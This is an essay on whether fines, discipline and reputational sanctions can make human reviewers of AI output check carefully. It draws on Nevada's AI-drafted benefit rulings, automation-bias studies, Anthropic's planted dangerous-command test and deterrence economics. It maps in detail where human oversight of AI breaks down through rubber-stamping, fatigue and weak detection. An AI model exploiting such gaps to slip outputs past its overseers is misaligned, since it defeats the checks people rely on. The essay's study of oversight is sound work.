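# Whether penalties and reputational sanctions can make human overseers of AI diligent

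## What overseers of AI are asked to do and how penalties might make them do it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means putting a person in charge of what an AI system produces, with the power to correct or reject it. Legislators, courts and employers rely on it in medicine, law, hiring, public benefits and software. Many of them back it with the threat that somebody will be fined, lose a lawsuit, be disciplined or be publicly embarrassed if the person lets a bad output through. The threat works only if it changes what the person does when deciding whether to approve an output, and it is far from obvious that it will.

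When someone in Nevada appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, for example, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the state's employment department (DETR) has brought in a Google-run AI tool that reviews the hearing record and the relevant law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must approve. In an award submission, DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), officials say the referees keep complete authority over each ruling and answer for it.

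Officials told the newspaper that the tool takes five minutes to produce a draft and that human review adds ten to thirty. Without AI, a ruling takes from ten minutes to several hours, and an earlier report by The Nevada Independent put the average at three hours. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* argued that the tool saves time only if the review is very cursory. The tool would still save time on the average appeal, since half an hour of review replaces three hours of writing. But the critic is about right about the simplest appeals, because a referee who could write the ruling in ten minutes gains nothing from a draft that takes ten to thirty minutes to review, unless the review is cut short.

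Under the contract, the tool must produce rulings that state workers judge correct at least nine times in ten, and the state would like a little better. At nine in ten, a referee who reviews every draft properly spends between 1 hour 40 minutes and 5 hours for each bad ruling found. If the tool improved to 99 in 100, finding each bad ruling would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. Signing a draft unread has no immediate consequence, and usually nothing goes wrong afterwards.

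### The basic terms

An *overseer* is a person whose job includes checking an AI system's output and correcting or rejecting it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring and intervening to reduce risk, and treats it as a role that someone can hold alongside others. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrules it when it is wrong is both user and overseer. So is a programmer whose AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) stops to ask permission before acting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is about this overlap.

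*Verification* is the effort an overseer makes to find out whether an output is right. An overseer can approve an output, with a signature or a click, without verifying it, and this is called *rubber-stamping*. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, makes much the same distinction between "ceremonial" and "substantive" review.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of searching for evidence oneself. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, define it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to a *commission error* when the overseer follows wrong machine advice, and to an *omission error* when the overseer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Participants in *Automation bias in electronic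 prescribing* made both errors, acting on false alerts and overlooking dangerous prescriptions when no alert appeared.

Nevada's tool could lead to either kind of error. In trials on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong state law and sometimes left out documents in the file. The department says it has fixed both faults. A referee who let the wrong citation stand would make a commission error, and one who never opened the omitted document would make an omission error. Neither error requires much trust in the tool, though. A referee may distrust it and still sign because the queue is long, which is rubber-stamping without automation bias.

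### Three reasons for a missed error

Evidence from programmers suggests that people can approve an AI's actions without checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an AI programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the 97% alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing human approval with an automated check, and the testers had no codebase of their own at risk, so people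 working on real projects may do better.

A figure for missed errors does not show why overseers missed them. An overseer who misses an error may have chosen not to check, may have tried to check but lost concentration, or may have lacked the time, information or authority to check properly.

Not checking can be a reasonable choice for an overseer. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer who skims a software change as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. Reconstructing what the code should do and running the tests takes far more effort than a click, and the consequences of a miss feel remote. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this kind of choice mathematically. A worker decides whether to give a task to the AI and how hard to verify the result, weighing personal gain from success, personal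 loss from failure and the effort involved. The institution has its own gains and losses. In the model, some workers who are poor at spotting AI errors delegate too much and check too little for the institution's good, even though they have no bias or false beliefs. In the paper's illustration, a failed task means a loss of 12 units for the institution and 6 for the worker. Penalties are meant to increase the worker's loss from failure.

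Employers often discourage checking, and in some workplaces overseers are already penalized for it. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that such pressures make it socially and cognitively rational to defer to the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a principle of oversight that overriding the AI should not hurt an overseer's career where managers measure throughput.

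Attention can fail even when a person fully intends to check. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for attention, and that experts show it as well as novices. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which very experienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion they saw was wrong, and novices' accuracy fell much further. Engineers at Anthropic, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, use the term "approval fatigue" for the gradual loss of attention among people who approve requests all day. The decline among the paid testers fits that description, but the testers may instead have decided partway through the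 session that reading was a waste of time.

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and at least 13 physicians missed each error. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, Medical Economics reported. But physicians sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts entirely unedited, according to a summary by Epocrates, or seven to nine physicians per draft. So for each faulty draft, at least four physicians changed the text and left the error in. They may have edited for tone and read the medical content carelessly, and some of those who changed nothing may have read every word. Still, plain rubber-stamping does not explain all of the misses.

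Other overseers are not given what they need to do the job. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to review properly. The problem may be common in government. Green (2022), whose work Jarmak discusses, compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent mentions lawsuits against health insurers in which doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per denied claim, which is too little time to read a medical file. The figure alone does not show whether the doctors or their employers set that pace.

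A threat works by changing what someone decides, so it can act directly only on the overseer who chose not to check. Jarmak cites four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the power to change the outcome, access to the evidence, self-control, and the intention to do the job. A penalty can create the intention, but it cannot provide a missing document or a working stop button, and it does little for someone whose concentration fails at the two-hundredth draft.

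Penalties may also improve oversight indirectly. An overseer who fears a sanction may take more breaks, ask for fewer cases or refuse to sign, and an employer who fears one may lower the quotas. But Jarmak observes that after an accident, organisations tend to blame whoever approved the action or was on call, even if that person lacked the means to prevent it. People in that position have good reason to protect themselves, perhaps by rejecting everything or leaving the job, but no reason to check more carefully.

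### From the AI's error to the sanction

Even an overseer who is free to check will take a threat seriously only if it is likely to be carried out. For that to happen, the AI must make an error, the overseer must miss it, and someone must later discover it and trace it to that overseer. A court, a licensing board, an employer or the public must then impose a sanction. The overseer must also have foreseen all this when approving the output, because an unexpected sanction can at best influence the next decision.

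This process can fail at any step. In Nevada, claimants have a motive to challenge a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful payment. A referee's signature makes it fairly easy to trace an error to the person responsible, but many workplaces have no such clear record. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, describes reviews after failures in which no one can establish who owned the AI-generated work, and teams that learn to avoid blame instead of learning from the mistake.

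Some invented numbers show how quickly the threat thins out. Suppose a referee signs a draft unread. One draft in ten is wrong, someone discovers one wrong ruling in five, investigators trace half of those to the referee's failure to read, and half of the traced cases end in a sanction. The chance that this signature brings a sanction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. That probability, the probability that a lapse is detected and sanctioned, is the *certainty* of the sanction. Its *severity* is its size once someone has detected the lapse, say $1,000. Multiplying the two gives the *expected penalty*, here $5, to set against ten to thirty minutes of reading. (Most crime research on certainty concerns detection alone, which is only part of the chain.)

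If the tool improves until only one draft in a hundred is wrong, the expected penalty drops to 50 cents, but reading each draft takes as long as before. Penalties imposed only after bad outcomes therefore become a weaker deterrent as the AI improves.

Checking also has to lower the expected penalty. Suppose careful reading catches half the errors, and a referee who misses an error faces the same sanction whether or not they read the file. Reading then lowers the expected penalty from $5 to $2.50, so the incentive to read is only $2.50.

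One way to get around the first link is to penalize overseers for failing to check, whether or not the AI made an error. An employer can put a known mistake, or *planted error*, into an overseer's work and see whether the overseer corrects it, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Outsiders usually see less. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can observe procedure, such as whether a company assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor proxy for whether that person can override the system.

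### Who imposes sanctions and who bears them

*Legal liability* covers damages, fines and occasionally prosecution. An organisation or its insurer usually pays, although courts can also hold individuals liable. The EU's AI Act likewise places the duty of human oversight on the companies that build and deploy high-risk systems. A party is *judgment-proof* when a penalty exceeds its assets, and increasing the penalty further does not deter it more. Bauer includes this limit in a model of AI providers. A salaried overseer would reach it much sooner than most companies.

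*Professional discipline* falls on the individual. A licensing body can reprimand a lawyer or suspend a doctor, and insurance cannot shift a suspension to someone else. But it applies only to licensed occupations, which excludes many of the people who now approve AI output. *Employer sanctions*, from a warning or a lost bonus to dismissal, also fall on the individual and can reach any employee. An employer can see logs and review times that a court would have to demand, so it could make sanctions far more certain than a court can. However, the employer often also wants reviews done quickly.

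A *reputational sanction* is a loss that a person or organisation suffers, without a legal order, because others think less of them. Examples are lost clients, a missed promotion or embarrassment. It can affect a company named in the press or a doctor whose colleagues hear of a mistake. It doesn't require proof to a legal standard, but people must find out what happened and care about it. *Audits* help detect failures and impose no loss themselves beyond the trouble of undergoing them. They make any sanction for those failures more certain because the overseer or organisation is more likely to be found out.

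Overseers control little besides their own effort, so sanctioning them does little about errors they miss for other reasons. The employer controls caseloads, access to files and whether overseers have the authority to reject the AI's output, so a sanction on the employer can address those causes too. The employer might respond by hiring more overseers, or might only tell the existing ones to be more careful.

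### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Economic models are used to calculate how large an expected penalty must be to make a self-interested overseer check, given assumptions about effort and detection. Crime studies measure how people respond in real life to the certainty and severity of punishment, though the people and temptations are very different from those in AI oversight. Field trials of audits are closer to AI oversight, since they follow working inspectors whose reports someone else re-examines. Laboratory experiments can vary how accountable people are when they use AI advice, but usually with small stakes and for a short time. Studies of public exposure and reputation show whether firms and professionals change their conduct when others are watching, and sometimes whether the change is an improvement. Court and disciplinary records show who was sanctioned but omit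 undiscovered lapses. Mock-jury experiments indicate whom ordinary people would blame, and malpractice studies test whether doctors practise differently when the threat of a lawsuit changes.

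## Economic models of penalties for not checking

### Certainty, severity and attitudes to risk

The $5 expected penalty for signing a Nevada draft unread comes from the standard economic model of punishment. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) treats breaking a rule as an ordinary choice, which a person makes if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Becker saw no need for a special theory of criminal character, so the model is easy to apply to overseers.

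Write *c* for certainty, *S* for severity and *Y* for what the person has after getting away with the lapse. The expected utility of the lapse is

(1 − *c*) × *U*(*Y*) + *c* × *U*(*Y* − *S*),

where *U* converts money into satisfaction. Raising either *c* or *S* lowers it. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average outcome, so *U*(*Y*) is just *Y* and the expression shrinks to *Y* − *cS*. Only the product matters. Moving from a 1-in-200 chance of losing $1,000 to a 1-in-100 chance adds $5 to the expected penalty, and so does doubling the fine to $2,000 at the old odds.

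For people who dislike risk, the severity of a penalty has a stronger effect than its probability. If an overseer has $10,000 and their utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook choice, a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as losing $10.53 for certain. A 1-in-200 chance of losing $2,000 is as bad as losing $11.15 for certain, because losing the second $1,000 reduces utility more than losing the first.

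Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed that certainty deters more than severity. In his model, this can be true only of people who like risk. Becker accepted the implication that offenders do, citing estimates for seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. Few employers would say that their claims referees like risk. Overseers may still respond more to certainty for reasons outside the model, for instance because they never think about a remote sanction. The arithmetic of expected penalties gives no reason to believe this, so the question has to be settled by evidence, such as the crime studies in the next section.

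### What happens as the AI improves

Becker's offender either commits an offence or doesn't. Checking comes in degrees, so a model of it needs a choice of effort. Suppose an overseer who puts effort *e*, between 0 and 1, into a draft catches an AI error with probability *e*. The effort costs *e*²/2, so each further bit of care costs more than the last. The AI errs with probability *p*, and someone discovers a missed error with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *S*. The overseer's expected cost per draft is then

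*e*²/2 + *p*(1 − *e*)*dS*.

As effort increases, the first term rises at rate *e* and the second falls at rate *pdS*, so the overseer chooses *e* = *pdS*, or *e* = 1 if *pdS* exceeds 1.

With *d* = 0.2, an employer who wants an effort of 0.5, enough to catch half the AI's errors, needs a penalty of 25 units when *p* is 0.1, 250 when it is 0.01 and 2,500 when it is 0.001. If full effort, which costs 0.5 units, represents half an hour of reading by someone who values an hour at $40, one unit is worth $40.

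| AI error rate | Penalty needed for effort of 0.5 | Expected penalty per draft at that effort | Most effort a $30,000 penalty can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $10 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $10 | 0.15 |

The expected penalty stays at $10 a draft because the sanction rises in inverse proportion to the error rate. On average, the scheme is no harsher on someone who reviews an excellent AI, but that reviewer can pay the sanction only if they have $100,000. An overseer with $30,000 to lose becomes judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full sanction, once the error rate drops below 1 in 300. Below that rate, the effort that a threat can produce falls in proportion to the error rate.

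Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that the offender's wealth limits how well fines in general can deter. If an act does harm *h* and the authorities detect it with probability *d*, the ideal fine is *h*/*d*, and deterrence falls short whenever the offender's wealth is less than that. They would add prison only after the fine has taken all of the offender's wealth, because prison uses up resources while a fine only transfers money. Dismissal or the loss of a licence could likewise deter overseers who can't pay a large enough fine, although suspending a doctor also deprives the public of that doctor's work.

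Polinsky and Shavell also show that for risk-neutral offenders the cheapest policy is the largest possible fine with little detection, since detection is expensive. Risk-averse people are deterred more by severity, but a smaller fine with more detection can still be better for them, because a rare and ruinous fine burdens them with risk. This case for smaller fines applies where people are penalized for causing harm, however careful they were.

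If a missed error does harm *h*, the effort that minimises the combined cost of reading and errors is *ph*. Effort should fall as the AI improves, because there is less to catch. A constant penalty of *h*/*d* produces the cost-minimising effort at every error rate. With an AI that errs once in 1,000 drafts, an effort of 0.5 is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least $20,000 of harm. The weakening effect of penalties as the AI improves is therefore a problem mainly where rare errors are very harmful. It is also a problem where the overseer is there to catch something besides the AI's usual mistakes, such as a sudden fault after a software update.

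### Paying for accuracy

Employers could reward good reviews instead of punishing bad ones, but rewards have problems sooner. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called the difficulty the "human-AI contracting paradox". When the AI rarely errs, an overseer who does nothing still submits correct work almost every time, so a bonus for correct work mostly pays for the AI's successes. The pay needed to keep people vigilant therefore rises as the AI improves. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm might delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. Similarly, in Colliard and Zhao's model, shirking succeeds more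 often when the AI is better, so a firm must pay a larger premium over the cost of effort to get diligence.

In the worked example, a bonus *R* for each correct draft produces effort proportional to *pR*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. An effort of 0.5 needs a bonus of $200 per correct draft when the AI errs in one draft in ten, and $20,000 when it errs in one in 1,000. At the lower error rate, the employer would pay that bonus on 9,995 of every 10,000 drafts.

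Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove general versions of this result, known as incentive collapse. Their model assumes that nobody observes the worker's effort, that pay depends only on which outputs turn out to be correct, and that pay cannot be negative. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the worker is risk-neutral, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. A more general theorem covers any rule that pays more for more correct outputs, including threshold bonuses. The required pay still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but for a risk-neutral worker the theorem guarantees only that it grows at least in proportion to log(1/*p*), which only triples as the error rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000.

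The general theorem also covers random spot checks. A supervisor who rechecks a tenth of the drafts will find nearly all of them correct whether or not the overseer read them, so the check gives the overseer little reason to read.

The proof of the general theorem assumes a single payment rule that must work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better by judging work in long batches. Suppose the tool errs once in 1,000 drafts, and the employer pays about $33,000 for each batch of 1,000 in which no wrong ruling is found. In the worked example, a referee would again choose an effort of 0.5 and would earn the bonus about 61% of the time. This would cost the employer $20 a draft on average, compared with almost $20,000 when the bonus is paid on each draft. However, somebody must find every wrong ruling in the batch. If only one in five is found, the batch has to be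 5,000 drafts long, which could take a referee a year or more.

The theorems also assume that pay cannot be negative. A penalty is then in effect a bonus paid in advance that the overseer returns after a mistake. An employer who wants to take $20,000 from someone with no other assets must first have paid that person $20,000. The collapse of accuracy bonuses and the judgment-proof limit both arise because nobody can lose more than they have. Overseers with savings or a career at stake can lose more than the fee for one draft, so penalties keep working on them for longer, though not indefinitely.

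### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose deliberately making errors common again. With probability *r*, the employer swaps the AI's draft for one with a known mistake, and pays a bonus *b* if the overseer corrects it. In the worked example, the overseer's expected gain from effort *e* is *rbe* − *e*²/2, which is greatest at *e* = *rb*, regardless of the AI's own error rate. If one draft in twenty contains a planted error and the bonus is 10 units, or $400, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

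A $400 penalty for missing a planted error has the same effect, since the overseer responds to the difference in payoff between catching the error and missing it. For an AI that errs once in 1,000 drafts, this penalty would replace the $100,000 one in the table, and most employees could pay it.

The scheme depends on overseers not knowing which drafts are tests. Overseers who can identify the tests will correct those and sign the other drafts unread. Even imperfect recognition reduces effort on ordinary drafts, because that effort depends on how likely the overseer thinks a draft is to be a test. If the overseer's estimate is 4% instead of 5%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

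Yin and colleagues suggest two ways of making the tests hard to recognise. An employer can alter good drafts, which is easy to do in quantity but may produce recognisable kinds of mistakes, or reuse real errors that earlier reviewers caught. Real errors look natural, but the supply is limited, and a new version of the AI may make different ones. Yin and colleagues also argue that recognition matters less when finding a mistake takes much more work than fixing it, because the overseer then has to read closely even to discover that a draft is a test.

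The employer must also know the right answer to every planted item, and overseers must know the rate and the bonus. Catching a planted error must require the same kind of reading as catching a real one. In Nevada, if a referee signed a planted ruling, the department would need to intercept it before it reached a claimant. Like any penalty, the scheme cannot help an overseer who lacks the relevant documents.

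Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated workers who maximise their own payoff. It cost 70% to 80% less than the alternatives to reach the same statistical precision. When simulated workers valued the bonus at only a quarter to three quarters of what the employer assumed, their effort fell but did not vanish. These results show only how well the scheme would work if people behaved as the model assumes. Airports have long planted images of weapons in security screeners' queues, and a later section covers field evidence of that kind.

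### When the auditor has a choice too

So far the probability of discovery has been a fixed number. In practice somebody decides how often to look, and that person also responds to incentives. Tsebelis (1990) analysed crime as a game between criminals and police, now usually called the inspection game. The same game can describe an overseer and an auditor. The overseer either reads a draft or skips it, which saves *g*. The auditor either inspects, at a cost *k*, or doesn't. If the auditor inspects a skipped review, the auditor gains a reward *v* and the overseer receives a penalty *S*, where *v* > *k* and *S* > *g*.

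If the auditor always inspected, the overseer would always read, and inspecting would be a waste. If the auditor never inspected, the overseer would always skip, and inspecting would be worthwhile. At equilibrium, both therefore choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. The overseer skips with probability *k*/*v*, because the auditor is indifferent when the skipping rate times *v* equals *k*. The auditor inspects with probability *g*/*S*, because the overseer is indifferent when the inspection rate times *S* equals *g*.

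The penalty affects only the inspection rate. Suppose reading a draft costs the overseer $20, an inspection costs the auditor $30, and a catch is worth $60 to the auditor. With a $100 penalty the auditor inspects 20% of drafts, and with a $1,000 penalty only 2%. The overseer skips half the drafts either way. Tsebelis concluded that harsher penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. To reduce skipping, an employer would have to make inspections cheaper or catches more valuable to the auditor. Rauhut (2015) explains more generally in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* that if both sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

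This result fails if the auditor cannot decide case by case whether to inspect. Suppose the employer commits itself to inspecting 5% of drafts, by contract or with software that draws the sample. With a $1,000 penalty, skipping a draft carries an expected penalty of $50, which no self-interested overseer would accept to save $20. Polinsky and Shavell assume this kind of commitment. In their model, an authority sets the detection rate first, and a harsher penalty does deter. The employer has to keep inspecting even when it seems pointless because every overseer is reading the drafts and the inspections find nothing. Software that plants errors at a fixed rate also commits the employer in this way.

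Severity also matters if the auditor's reward grows with the penalty. An agency that keeps the fines it imposes gains more from each catch when fines rise, which raises *v* and reduces skipping. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) criticises Tsebelis's result on related grounds, arguing that the players' payoffs are not independent, particularly in tax evasion, and that reading the game in terms of mixed strategies is misleading.

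An employer who hands the auditing to someone else has difficulty committing to a level of monitoring. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees how many offenders its agent catches, but not how hard the agent looked or how many offenders there were. A low count could mean diligent overseers or a lazy auditor. When several levels of monitoring would produce the same count, the authority can get the agent to deliver only the lowest. As a result, a higher expected punishment can reduce deterrence. If the agent strongly wants to reduce offending, the pattern reverses and the authority can get only high levels of monitoring.

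People in laboratories follow the equilibrium only partly. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced an experimental test of it, and *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) then reported two experiments with 196 participants in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Over 30 rounds, half could then steal from one another, and the others could pay to inspect them. Stealing gained 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. In theory, the harsher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspections did fall, but by less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not perfectly strategic.

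*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) found the opposite of what Tsebelis's game predicts, but only when penalties were set deliberately. In its online experiment with 675 participants, one player could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and another, the enforcer, chose how likely the taker was to be caught, with higher probabilities costing more. Enforcers chose higher detection probabilities at higher penalties when a participant had deliberately chosen the penalty, but not when a computer drew it at random. The experiment doesn't test Tsebelis's game directly, because its enforcers were protecting a donation, while the auditor in that game is motivated by a reward.

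The potential takers in this experiment saw the penalty but not the detection probability. On average, they expected about the same risk of detection whatever the penalty was. An employer that raises penalties and audits more would therefore do better to announce the extra audits than to count on overseers to infer them from the penalties.

Experiments by Nosenzo and others, including *Inducing Good Behavior*, compare rewards with punishments in inspection games. When employers could reward or punish workers even without inspecting them, rewards worked better than punishments. Employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards.

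### Overseers who differ in ability and beliefs

The same penalty produces different amounts of checking from different people. In the worked example, suppose one overseer is half as good at spotting errors, so that effort *e* catches an error with probability *e*/2. Each unit of effort then avoids half as much expected penalty, so this overseer chooses half as much effort and is a quarter as likely to catch an error.

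Beliefs about the AI matter in a similar way. An overseer who thinks the tool errs once in 100 drafts, when it errs once in ten, responds to an ordinary penalty with a tenth of the effort that an accurate belief would produce. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time among projects. When workers overestimate the AI, they withdraw so much effort that a larger and more capable AI can lower combined performance over some range. Planted errors help because the incentive they create does not depend on how accurate the overseer thinks the AI is.

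In Huang and colleagues' model, workers can also do the task without the AI. A worker's gain or loss from delegating is proportional to how often they delegate, so their best choice is to delegate always or never. Slightly different workers can behave quite differently, and changing their incentives can help the institution up to a point and then hurt it, or the reverse.

The illustrative settings in their paper can be used to work out the effect of a larger penalty. The AI gets 65% of tasks right, and a worker without it gets 75% right. Success is worth 8 units to the worker, and doing the task by hand costs 2 units. When verifying at full effort, one worker detects 23% of the AI's errors and another detects 17%. If they lose 6 units for a failure, both delegate everything to the AI without verifying its work. If they lose 13, the better detector starts to verify, at about two-thirds of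 full effort, and the other switches to working by hand.

Verifying the AI's output and working by hand both improve accuracy. The worker who verifies gets about 69% of tasks right, and the one who stops using the AI gets 75%. But if the employer requires everyone to use the AI, the worker who is worse at spotting errors keeps approving its output unread despite the higher penalty, because checking would catch too few errors to be worth the effort.

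## Crime studies of certainty and severity of punishment

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of a $1,000 fine deters a risk-neutral person as much as doubling the fine. Cesare Beccaria, who founded deterrence theory in the eighteenth century, thought certainty mattered more than severity, and most later reviewers of the evidence agree with him. *Criminal Deterrence and Sentence Severity* (von Hirsch, Bottoms and colleagues, 1999) found that crime rates were much more weakly associated with severity than with certainty. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) found strong evidence that certainty deters and little evidence that harsher punishment adds much, though it described its conclusions as tentative. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review for policymakers, ranks the perceived risk of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by swiftness and then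 severity.

Punishment follows an offence only if someone catches the offender, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts and a judge imposes a sentence. In *Deterrence*, Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the first of these steps. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 review by Nagin, reports no evidence that a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment deters more, partly because few studies have tested it. For the Nevada referee, then, crime research supports raising the chance that someone discovers an unread draft. It doesn't show whether a more certain sanction after the discovery would help.

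An earlier review, *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 1998), separates the effect of having a system of punishment at all from the effect of making it slightly tougher. Nagin was convinced that police, courts and prisons together prevent a great deal of crime, but thought this of limited use to policymakers, who can only make small changes to an existing system. Many overseers currently face no formal sanction for careless checking, so a first sanction might affect them more than the research on longer prison terms suggests.

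### Patrols, prison terms and a quiz

Some of the best evidence on certainty comes from police patrols. A small share of street addresses produces about half of all calls to the police. The criminologists Sherman and Weisburd randomly chose some of these "hot spots" to receive roughly twice the usual patrols. According to Nagin, total crime calls there fell by 6% to 13% compared with the other hot spots. A later review of nine such evaluations found significant reductions in crime in seven, and no sign that crime had moved to nearby areas. Nagin attributes most of this to police acting as "sentinels", whose presence stops people from committing crimes.

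Helland and Tabarrok studied whether longer sentences deter crime, using California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious felony could bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people with two such convictions to people who had one, had been tried for a second, and had been convicted instead of a lesser offense. The two groups were similar in age, race and time already served. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes, so the threat of a very long sentence deterred some crime. But the extra prison time probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

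Other increases in severity had no detectable effect. Offenders in Florida face much harsher punishment once they turn 18, but Lee and McCrary found only a tiny drop in offending at that age, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nagin concludes that deterrence has diminishing returns. Adding years to an already long sentence deters little crime compared with the first weeks in jail.

Nagin and Pogarsky (2003), in *Experimental Investigation of Deterrence*, tested certainty and severity in the same experiment. They recruited 256 people to fill in a survey and gave them the chance to earn a cash bonus by cheating on a quiz. They randomly varied how likely and how harsh the threatened punishment was. People cheated less when detection was more likely, but harsher punishment made no detectable difference. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of severity.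 Still, cheating on a quiz is closer than burglary to an overseer taking a shortcut.

### Why detection might matter more than the punishment

Part of the explanation may be that people discount the future. The participants who cheated in Nagin and Pogarsky's experiment tended to be more focused on the present and more prone to judge matters in their own favour. Suppose someone gives each year in prison 80% of the weight of the year before. A ten-year sentence then counts as about 4.5 years and a twenty-year sentence as about 4.9. Doubling the sentence makes the threat only 11% worse, while doubling the chance of a ten-year sentence makes it twice as bad. This reasoning doesn't apply to fines, since the second $1,000 is due on the same day as the first.

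People also can't respond to a penalty they have never heard of. The National Institute of Justice says that offenders know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, and that seeing a police officer influences them more than a new law does. An employer can prevent this lack of knowledge fairly easily by telling overseers what the penalties are.

The explanation most relevant to office work is that getting caught is itself a punishment. An arrest can bring disapproval from friends and family and a loss of standing, whatever the court later decides. Suppose an overseer caught skipping a check would be fined $500 and suffer embarrassment they would pay $1,500 to avoid. Doubling the fine would raise the total loss from $2,000 to $2,500, increasing the expected loss by a quarter, while doubling the chance of detection would double the expected loss.

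Nagin's 1998 review adds that stigma depends on rarity, since a criminal record cannot isolate people socially where most people have one. About 86% of Anthropic's paid testers failed to refuse the dangerous command. In an office with a similar failure rate, reviewers would have no reason to be ashamed of missing a planted error.

### The case for severity

Certain detection should not deter anyone if no penalty follows, except through embarrassment. Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, argue that many researchers have overlooked this in their statistics. The expected penalty is the chance of being arrested and convicted multiplied by the severity of the sentence, but many studies add the effects of arrests, convictions and sentences, as though a longer sentence deterred just as much when police caught nobody. Mendes and McDonald surveyed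 39 analyses and expected severity to show an effect in the multiplicative models but not in the additive ones. Twenty-eight of the analyses fitted that pattern. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* goes further and argues that certainty's apparently greater deterrent effect may result from how researchers set up their equations.

The older findings in favour of certainty are also suspect because, as Durlauf and Nagin explain, errors in counting crimes can produce such findings even when certainty has no effect. If two towns each have 1,000 burglaries and send 100 burglars to prison, but the police in one town record only half the burglaries, that town will appear to have half as much crime and a 20% chance of prison instead of 10%. Certainty then seems to have halved crime, although the towns differ only in their records. Miscounting crimes doesn't automatically link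 crime to sentence length in this way. The multiplicative models don't remove the problem, because they still divide by the number of recorded crimes. Crime also affects punishment, for example when a crime wave overwhelms the courts, and the older studies mostly failed to separate this from the effect of punishment on crime.

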